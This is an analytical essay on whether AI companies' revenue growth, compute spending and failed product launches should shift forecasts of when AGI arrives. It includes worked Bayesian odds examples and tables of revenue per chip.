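In 2026 the forecaster Thomas Larsen made a much more aggressive version of the argument. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025, and Larsen thought this growth might continue. He also assumed the leading AI company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when someone built AGI, which he defined as roughly the point at which losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing the humans would.

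If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year, it would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates. Larsen set the lower limit at $100 billion because he thought AGI was unlikely before the end of 2026. At the upper limit, one company's revenue would equal about a tenth of today's world output, and the whole AI industry's revenue would equal perhaps more than half.

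Larsen was more confident in these limits than in the growth rate, which he expected to fall. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, ahead of the $68 billion that tenfold growth would have produced. But it had risen from $65 billion over the previous three months, a rate of only 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, Anthropic would reach $100 billion in January 2027 and $10 trillion in the spring of 2032, so Larsen's two-year window would last more than five years.

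But three months of slower growth is weak evidence. Before the 2026 boom, Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's growth might already be slowing, because its revenue had been growing sevenfold a year since July 2025, down from tenfold. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI found that after reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic grew tenfold per year and OpenAI grew 3.4-fold per year. Anthropic's tenfold growth may not last, because it was overtaking a larger rival and can't keep gaining market share forever. Its growth should eventually fall towards the industry's.

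Critics also called Larsen's argument circular. A company could hardly earn $10 trillion a year from AI without having built something like AGI, so predicting that revenue already assumes AGI. One critic compared the argument to extrapolating the growth of a puppy that doubles in size within a few weeks. The puppy would have to be a mutant to keep growing at that rate, but its growth so far is no reason to conclude that it is one.

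Larsen's defenders replied that we know puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do any job in the economy. They added that revenue measures how quickly AI is becoming useful, which is evidence about when it will be able to do most work.

The critics are right about the top of Larsen's range. If revenue can't exceed a certain level without AGI, then extending the trend past that level adds no evidence that AGI is coming. But revenue has grown this far without AGI, and that growth is evidence against the view that AI would remain a niche product.

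By contrast, a company can reach the bottom of the range, $100 billion in revenue, without AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year. Anthropic will probably pass $100 billion soon, but that alone will be weak evidence that it is close to AGI.

The speed of revenue growth helps somewhat in distinguishing AGI from wide adoption of weaker models. One of the defenders conceded that models only a little better than today's might earn $10 trillion after another decade of adoption. Reaching that level by 2029 would be much stronger evidence of AGI, because there wouldn't be time to build products and reorganise industries around weaker models.

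### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Erdil in 2025 with his own extrapolation, although he didn't particularly like the method. He asked when AI would account for a fifth of US output, or about $6 trillion a year. He guessed that AI might add ten times as much to output as AI companies collect in revenue, so US revenue of $600 billion would be enough. If revenue started at $10 billion in 2025 and tripled every year, it would reach that level in about 3.7 years, in 2029. If AI added only three times as much as the companies collect, the date would be about a year later.

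Greenblatt thought revenue could easily grow more slowly than forecast. AI progress could stall, investment or chip factories could fall short, or most of the growth so far could have come from a few industries with limited demand. Revenue could also grow faster if better models became useful for many more kinds of work or helped firms adopt them. He estimated about a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least exponentially and reach his target before 2030.

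He concluded that revenue extrapolation makes timelines of under four years plausible but can't rule out much longer ones or settle the main disagreements. That still seems right, even though revenue has grown faster than he assumed. His trend would have put the whole industry at about $95 billion by the end of November 2026, well below the $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. A year and a half of revenue above the trend doesn't show that chip factories or demand will keep up until 2029.

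### Revenue in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used revenue as one of three measures to forecast what it calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other two measures were the length of the coding tasks AI can complete and "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

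The forecasters extended their fit between the Epoch Capabilities Index and the leading company's revenue, then guessed how much that company would be earning when it built an Automated Coder. They expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate. At those rates, a tenfold error in that revenue guess would shift the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

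The forecasters trusted coding uplift more than revenue, partly because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how much its maker would earn. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

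But uplift is harder to measure than revenue. Kokotajlo's estimate drew partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, while METR's study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give about 33 months instead of 21.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the assumptions for each method. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

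Revenue played little part in the project's next forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. It focused on a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

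The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The simple models in the new forecast extrapolate trends in research ability, in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and in the share of research tasks that AI performs, but not in revenue. The forecasters also kept their August model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's findings, so revenue could have affected the result only indirectly.

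Some readers thought the project had moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon be good at everything else, where data may be harder to collect.

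METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic had also greatly increased the compute its researchers could use. If that is right, a company can speed up its research by using chips that could otherwise have served customers. Its revenue might then grow more slowly while its models improve faster.

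### Compute, the share for customers and revenue per unit

An AI company's revenue can be written as

revenue = compute × share used for inference × revenue per unit of inference compute

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on compute for research and for serving customers. About 20% of that went on serving customers, and each dollar of that share brought in about $6.80, which gives the $16.3 billion of revenue Anthropic reported. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a slightly less favourable estimate of $50 million in revenue per megawatt of computing capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million.

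Each of the three factors has limits. Compute depends on how many chips the industry can make and afford. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single company's compute can grow faster if it buys a larger share of those chips. The share of compute used for inference can't exceed 100%, so Anthropic could raise its share at most fivefold from 20%, and only by stopping all research. Revenue per unit depends on how much work a chip can do and what customers will pay for that work.

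The breakdown also helps assess another commenter's objection to Larsen's forecast, that Anthropic had grown largely by giving customers a bigger share of its chips and would soon have to earn much more from each unit of compute. If Anthropic's compute tripled in a year, tenfold revenue growth would require a 3.3-fold increase from the inference share and revenue per unit of inference compute combined. Raising the inference share from 20% to 67% would be enough for one year, but a similar increase would be impossible the next year because the share can't exceed 100%.

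The table compares Anthropic's revenue with its total spending on compute. The spending figures for 2023 and 2026 come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The 2025 figure is an Epoch AI estimate reproduced in *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (Awesome Capital, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
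| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $0.09 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.67 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | $68 billion | just under $40 billion | about $1.70 |

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 15-fold from 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Most of that growth came from a sixfold increase in compute spending, and the rest came from an increase of about 2.5-fold in revenue per dollar of compute. These figures are imprecise because Epoch AI based its 2025 estimate on projections reported by The Information, and the 2026 figure includes some infrastructure.

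The table doesn't show how much of the 2.5-fold rise came from a larger inference share. Epoch AI also estimates how Anthropic split its 2025 compute spending between research and other uses, but that estimate is based on the same projections, so comparing it with the figures Anthropic reported for 2026 would give only a rough answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they allocate their compute. If they did, forecasters could tell whether a company was earning more from its customers or just doing less research.

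### Has revenue per chip risen?

Erdil claimed in April 2025 that revenue per chip hadn't grown since the launch of ChatGPT, despite much better models. He measured chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit has the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The world had a few million of these, and AI revenue was in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, or around $10,000 per chip.

The claim still seems to hold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses the company's disclosed power capacity to estimate that it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, apparently at the end of 2025. The paper draws on less information about Anthropic, which had significantly fewer chips. The table assumes that Anthropic had one million and that each company's chip count has since grown as fast as its compute spending, which You estimates is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling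 at Anthropic.

| Company and date | Run rate | H100-equivalents | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $19 billion | 1.7 million | $11,000 |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | about 4.7 million | $11,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1 million (assumed) | $9,000 |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | about 3.2 million | $25,000 |

By these estimates, OpenAI's revenue per chip didn't rise in 2026, while Anthropic's nearly tripled. The chip counts could be far off, but Anthropic's revenue per chip would still be about $21,000 if its compute had been growing fivefold a year. OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion in September if cloud sales are counted Anthropic's more generous way, and using that figure for November would raise OpenAI's revenue per chip to about $15,000.

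Revenue per chip can stay flat even when chips become much more productive. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 77% more work. If prices for the same work fell by 43%, customers would receive the whole gain and revenue per unit of computing power would stay flat. OpenAI's aggressive price cuts may have had roughly this effect.

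Revenue per chip could be much higher if models improved enough. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price. According to the article, though, adding millions of such engineers might make each one less valuable.

That figure also makes the circularity in Larsen's forecast easier to see. To earn $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028, Anthropic's run rate would have to grow about 123-fold from its October level. Each chip would then have to earn about $150,000 a year if Anthropic's compute kept growing fourfold a year, or about $290,000 if it only tripled each year. These averages include chips used for research, which earn nothing directly. Larsen's upper limit therefore requires each chip to earn roughly as much as a human engineer, which is close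 to assuming the AGI he was trying to forecast.

### When a product fails and chips are scarce

Customers seem to want more AI than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

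Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips for serving customers. It assigns 80,000 to a coding agent and 20,000 to a new video product, and expects each chip to earn $50,000 a year. The video product then fails and earns only $5,000 per chip. But other customers are waiting to use the coding agent, and they would pay $45,000 a year for each extra chip. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What happens | Coding revenue | Video revenue | Total |
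|---|---|---|---|
| Both products sell as planned | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Video fails and keeps its chips | $4.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Video fails and the company moves its chips to coding | $4.9 billion | none | $4.9 billion |

The video product misses its target by 90%, but the company loses only 2% of its planned revenue. The number of chips and the share used for inference are unchanged, and revenue per chip falls only slightly. If no customers were waiting, the company would lose 18%.

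A shortage of chips also limits how much revenue a successful release can add. If the release takes chips from a product that was already selling well, total revenue rises only by the difference between what the two products earn on those chips. A forecaster who sees only total revenue could therefore miss both a failed release and a successful one.

The loss is larger in the short run if the company uses the freed chips for research, as OpenAI did with some of Sora's, because a smaller share of its chips then runs inference.

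A single failed product doesn't easily explain a stall in a company's total revenue, because the company should be able to use that product's chips elsewhere. OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November 2026. If its compute was still tripling every year, it had about 20% more by the end of those two months, so its revenue per unit of compute fell by about a sixth. OpenAI may have cut prices faster than use grew, had more chips than it could sell at its current prices, or used more of them for research. Its decision to double the Pro plans' usage limits in late October fits the first two explanations better. If OpenAI did move chips to research, though, that could have stalled its revenue while making its models improve faster.

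## How far a weak release should move a forecast

A single product that sells badly should usually lower a forecaster's probability of short timelines by only a few percentage points, because companies launch plenty of failed products even in a boom. A long stall in revenue across the whole industry should lower it far more, since combined revenue would rarely stop growing for a year if AI were about to transform the economy.

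### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI able to do most remote work will arrive by the end of 2030. Call that outcome "near" and anything later "far". A new release then sells badly, and the forecaster wants to know how much to lower the 40%.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 40% chance is the same as odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. The rule is

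odds after = odds before × (probability of the miss if AI is near ÷ probability of the miss if AI is far)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the miss was equally likely either way and the forecast shouldn't change. The further it falls below 1, the more the miss should lower the forecast. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### Illustration: one product sells badly

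Say that a given release has a 0.5 probability of missing if AI is near and 0.6 if it is far. Both numbers are high because new products often fail for ordinary reasons. The second is a little higher because weaker models should produce more failures. Then

0.67 × (0.5 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.56

0.56 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 36%

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AI is near in 400 and far in 600. The release misses in 200 of the futures where AI is near and 360 of those where it is far. So AI is near in 200 of the 560 futures with a miss, or about 36%.

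Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 0.05 and 0.06 would also give 36%. A forecaster who began at 80% would end at 77%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 8%.

### Illustration: industry revenue stalls

If the combined revenue of all the leading AI companies stopped growing for a year, a 40% forecast that AI is near would drop to 14%. This assumes that such a year has a probability of 0.1 if AI is near and 0.4 if it is far, so the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.67 × (0.1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.17.

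The 0.1 is based on a participant's argument in *Comments on AI 2027* that if AGI were close in 2027, revenue should be rising and investment continuing, even if more slowly. The 0.4 is higher because customers or chips could easily run out over a decade or more. Both numbers are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would make the forecast 25%.

A stall could also delay AI directly, because revenue helps pay for chips. Another participant in that discussion argued that if superhuman coding took until 2028 instead of 2027, AGI might slip to the mid-2030s or later under some plausible financial models. The reply was that a one-year slip was unlikely to cause such a long delay.

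Weak sales needn't quickly force a company to cut spending. Forlini cites press reports that OpenAI has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. But a source told her it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate.

### AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. Yet they wrote that the computer-use agents of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage", while specialised coding and research agents began to transform their professions.

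The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by some of the same people, judged both predictions broadly correct. It cited ChatGPT agent for the first. For the second, it quoted Anthropic's September 2025 announcement that Claude Code had passed $500 million in run-rate revenue and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

Someone who believed this scenario should not have moved to longer timelines when ChatGPT agent lost its users, because they had expected that to happen. But they shouldn't have become much more confident either, because people with long timelines also expected weak agents. The prediction was also fairly easy. Operator had been on sale for ten weeks and failed most desktop tasks, and graders have a lot of discretion over what counts as "widespread".

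The scenario's numerical predictions are harder to argue about:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 65% by August 2025 | 45% in July 2025, 73% by the end of the year |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 85% by August 2025 | about 75% in August, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
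| Leading company's run rate, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company's run rate, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion at Anthropic by the end of October |

On 18 July 2025, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, wingspan (2025) pointed out in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that the best scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench, the first two rows of the table, were 20 and 10 points below what the AI 2027 scenario had forecast. wingspan thought this should "perhaps nudge us towards slightly longer timelines". If everything took twice as long as in the scenario, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027.

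Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed with the nudge. But he thought wingspan was reading too much into a few early data points if they were a big part of the case against 2027. He also said that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August. Scores on OSWorld passed the prediction before the end of the year, at most four months late, but scores on SWE-bench did not reach 85% in 2025.

The grading in February put overall progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. To adjust a forecast, the group divides the time to each event by that pace. Superintelligence comes about 33 months into the scenario, so at 65% of the pace it would come after 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the date to mid-2030.

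The 65% depends a good deal on the averaging method. Other methods gave results from 58% to 84%. The people who made the predictions also graded them. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

### Products missed while revenue beat the forecasts

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was slightly ahead of the scenario. Other forecasts were much too low. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen that year, and Epoch AI analysed their answers. The median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

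These were not skeptics. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting point. The survey listed the companies' current run rate as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low.

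So in the year when GPT-4.5 left the API and ChatGPT agent lost most of its users, total revenue came in at almost twice the forecast. Suppose that a surprise this large had a probability of 0.3 if AI is near and 0.15 if it is far. (Both numbers are invented.) Combining it with one product's miss gives

0.67 × (0.5 ÷ 0.6) × (0.3 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.1

and the forecast rises from 40% to 53%. The good news about the total easily outweighs the bad news about the product.

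A likelihood ratio of 2 may be too high, though. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. People who disagree about the 2030s can make similar predictions for next year, and when they do, next year's results can't do much to settle their disagreement.

Patel remarked that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI treats revenue as a possible counterexample, because it suggests that models became useful faster than either group expected.

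### How the cause changes the answer

The probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 are for an unexplained miss. A forecaster who knows why the release sold badly can make a better estimate. The table splits the two probabilities by main cause, using invented numbers that add up to the same totals. The last column starts from 40%.

| Main cause of the miss | Probability if near | Probability if far | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after |
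|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 29% |
| Unreliability | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Slow adoption or unclear purpose | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Price too high | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 40% |
| A better or cheaper rival | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | 40% |
| Scarce chips | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Any cause | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 36% |

A weak release should move a forecast most when the product lacks a capability that most remote work requires. Sora's lack of editing tools is very weak evidence about office work. An agent that forgets half its instructions during a two-hour job is much stronger evidence, especially if several generations of models have had the same problem. Even then, forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research first may not change their forecasts much. Patel, for example, still thinks models can't learn on the job, but he expects automated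 research to fix that.

**Unreliability** is weaker evidence than a missing capability because error rates have been falling quickly. The best agents' error rate per step on OSWorld fell by about four-fifths in 17 months. An unreliable agent in 2025 should not have surprised a forecaster who had already allowed for that much time. If reliability stopped improving for a year or more, forecasters should treat unreliability like a missing capability.

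Slow adoption matters much less for a forecast of what AI can do, like this one, than for a forecast of economic growth or unemployment, because AI can't change an economy that isn't using it. An unclear purpose matters even less than slow adoption, since the company can often fix it by redesigning the product.

**A high price** is usually a temporary problem, because the cost of any given level of ability has been falling fast. GPT-4.5 is a partial exception. If customers were reluctant to pay mainly because a much larger model brought only modest gains, the underlying problem was capability rather than price. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run since GPT-4.5. Models kept improving anyway, so the disappointment with GPT-4.5 should have moved forecasts less than it seemed to at the time.

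A rival's success moves revenue from one company to another. If customers switched because the rival's model was better, AI as a whole has advanced.

**Scarce chips** can even be a reason to expect slightly shorter timelines, because companies ration a product when demand exceeds what they can supply. But a shortage that lasted for years would also slow research, so the true ratio could easily be 1 or lower.

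The cause is often uncertain, in which case the forecaster can average the last column, weighting each row by the probability of that cause. If a weak release is equally likely to be due to a rival or a missing capability, the forecast should fall to about 35%.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to count failed products and ignore total revenue. All the misses in this report happened while the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 20-fold, from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to about $131 billion. A company that launches more products will also have more failures, even if its failure rate is no higher. If half of all launches fail, a company that launches 20 products has ten failures, and one that launches four has two.

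People also treat linked misses as if they were independent. Multiplying the odds by 0.83 for each of six misses would lower the forecast from 40% to 18%, nearly as big a change as for a year-long stall in the whole industry. But all six came from one company, and several shared a cause. ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator and inherited many of its weaknesses, so once Operator had struggled, another miss was likely whether AI was near or far. If the probability of that second miss was 0.80 with AI near and 0.84 with AI far, it should lower the forecast only from 36% to 35%. Treating it as independent would lower the forecast to 32%.

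Judging too early is harder to avoid, because new figures always look important. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, almost 50% in the third, and then apparently not at all for two months. Anyone who extrapolated from each figure in turn would have changed their forecast three times in about six months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed direction too. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, but then Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February 2026 the group thought AI was speeding up research by less than its scenario had predicted. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. It helps to decide in advance when to judge each measure, such as three months after launch for a product's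 retention and a full year for industry revenue.

The opposite error is to explain away every miss. There are enough possible causes that a determined optimist can always find a harmless one. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this. In the illustration of one product, the overall probability of a miss is 0.56. If the release does well instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 and the forecast rises to 45.5%. The two possible results have to average out to the starting point:

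0.56 × 35.7% + 0.44 × 45.5% ≈ 40%

Someone who would have become more confident in a forecast after a successful release has to become less confident after a weak one. The best way to avoid counting only the successes is to write down, before the release, how probable the forecast would be after each outcome.

Skeptics can make the same mistake by always expecting revenue growth to slow next year. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that the burden of proof is on people who expect this. A commenter on the post replied that a trend is no use without an explanation of what drives it. Tesla, for example, grew very fast for a few years, but nobody should have concluded that it would take over the world economy. This is a fair objection to extrapolating forever, but a skeptic who expects growth to slow should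 still say roughly when, and shorten their timelines if it hasn't slowed by then.

### What revenue can't show

Companies earn nothing from models they haven't released. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. Someone following only OpenAI's sales that month would have seen no growth.

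It is unclear how long companies usually have their best models before customers get them. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading guessed that in early 2026 the delay for coding agents was only about a month. A gap that short would hardly matter. The gap could widen if a company decided that its best model was too dangerous to sell, or worth more to its own researchers than to customers.

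Revenue also leaves out AI companies' use of their own models. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at API list prices, according to The Rundown AI's report on a study OpenAI published in November. That is about $600,000 over 250 working days. Emberson found that researchers' use had recently been doubling about every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That pace can't last long, since six more doublings would bring the median to more than $150,000 a day.

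The omission is small in dollars. If 1,000 researchers each used $600,000 a year, the total would be $600 million, or 1.2% of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. But it matters because the researchers are giving research tasks to AI agents, which are completing a larger share of them. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

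These figures have weaknesses too. Researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The researchers also still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

But some of them also said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, AI contributed to the research behind the model whose weak debut people blamed for OpenAI's flat sales. A forecaster who looked only at the debut would have missed that contribution, which matters more for timelines.

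These blind spots make even an industry-wide stall less informative. If AI were near, companies might deliberately move chips from customers to research, which could stall revenue. Someone who takes this possibility seriously should raise the probability of a stall if AI is near, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.2. The probability that AI is near is then the 25% calculated earlier instead of 14%.

### What would justify a large revision

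A large move towards longer timelines would need evidence that rules out the harmless explanations. The strongest case would combine these observations:

- The leading companies' combined revenue barely grows for a full year, so that neither a rival's success nor a bad quarter can explain it.
- The amount of work customers buy also stops growing, which rules out price cuts.
- Chips are easy to get and the cost of renting them falls, which rules out a shortage.
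- New models come out during that year and don't restart growth.
- Agents inside the companies stop getting better at research tasks, which rules out the possibility that progress has simply moved out of customers' sight.

The forecast should fall less than in the illustration if only the first of these happened, and probably more if all five did, since it is hard to see why they would occur together shortly before AI became able to do most remote work.

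The evidence in early December 2026 falls far short of this. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, but the two largest companies' combined run rate still rose by about a quarter between August and November. GPT-6.2 therefore looks like a single product that sold badly. Competition and falling prices are among the most plausible causes, so its weak sales should lower a 40% forecast by a few points at most. If Anthropic's sales also stalled through the first half of 2027, that would be a good reason to reconsider.

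Revenue could also justify shortening timelines a lot. One reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests watching for when revenue from AI coding seems about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. Customers would be unlikely to spend that much on a tool that only helped engineers a little.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters, however, made the biggest recent revision in November 2026 mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, not because of sales. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. The report wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a forecaster could reasonably revise less than they did. But it measured AI's effect on research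 much more directly than any sales figure could, and it came out in the middle of OpenAI's two flat months.
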